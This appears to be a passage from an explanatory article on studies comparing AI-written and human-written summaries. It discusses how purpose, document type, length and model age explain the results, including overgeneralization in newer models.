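| EU laws (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues) | Official summary writers | Screened raters | Five leading models (2026) | Content and style separately | People on content |

### Subject, purpose or the age of the model?

A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters beat peer reviewers, but one ten times as large lost heavily to ASIC's staff. A weak model therefore can't be the whole explanation for the ASIC result. In the ASIC trial, the staff had the same instructions as the model, and the people who scored the summaries used criteria that matched what the agency wanted. The peer reviewers, by contrast, were judged on a task they hadn't set out to do.

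The other comparisons mostly fit this explanation. People did well when they wrote for the readers the judges had in mind, as the press officers and the *Journal Watch* experts did. A model can adapt a summary to some features of its purpose if the prompt states them. When Fonseca and Cohen asked for an abstract in the first person, the share of Llama 2's sentences written that way rose from about 1% to 84%. But it is harder to put into a prompt everything a press officer knows about what might mislead a reporter.

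There is less evidence on how subject matter affects the results. These studies cover computer science, medicine, biology and regulation, but each used different writers, judges and models, so a difference between two fields could easily come from those instead. The type of document may matter more than the field. ChatGPT did better on review articles than on research papers from the same group of journals, and the same writers judged both. The lengths of the document and summary probably matter too, given the results for long scientific papers and local government meetings.

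Newer models almost certainly lack some of these faults. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could write a six-sentence summary on request, but were off by three or four sentences on average when asked for 14. Llama 2 also read at most 4,096 tokens at a time in that study, so a long government submission would have been hard to process in one piece. Current models can read far longer documents, so they should find more of the references that ASIC wanted.

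Overgeneralization, by contrast, mostly increased from the older models to those tested in March 2025. If preference training is the cause, more capable models could overgeneralize too. Repeating the *Journal Watch* comparison with current models would show whether they still do. Adding a prompt that asks for the past tense and the limits of each study would show how easily users could correct the problem.

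A rerun of the AAAS trial would be just as useful if reporters did the judging. Eisenstadt says her team has considered asking some of them to compare its summaries with a model's side by side, but she doubts many would have the time.
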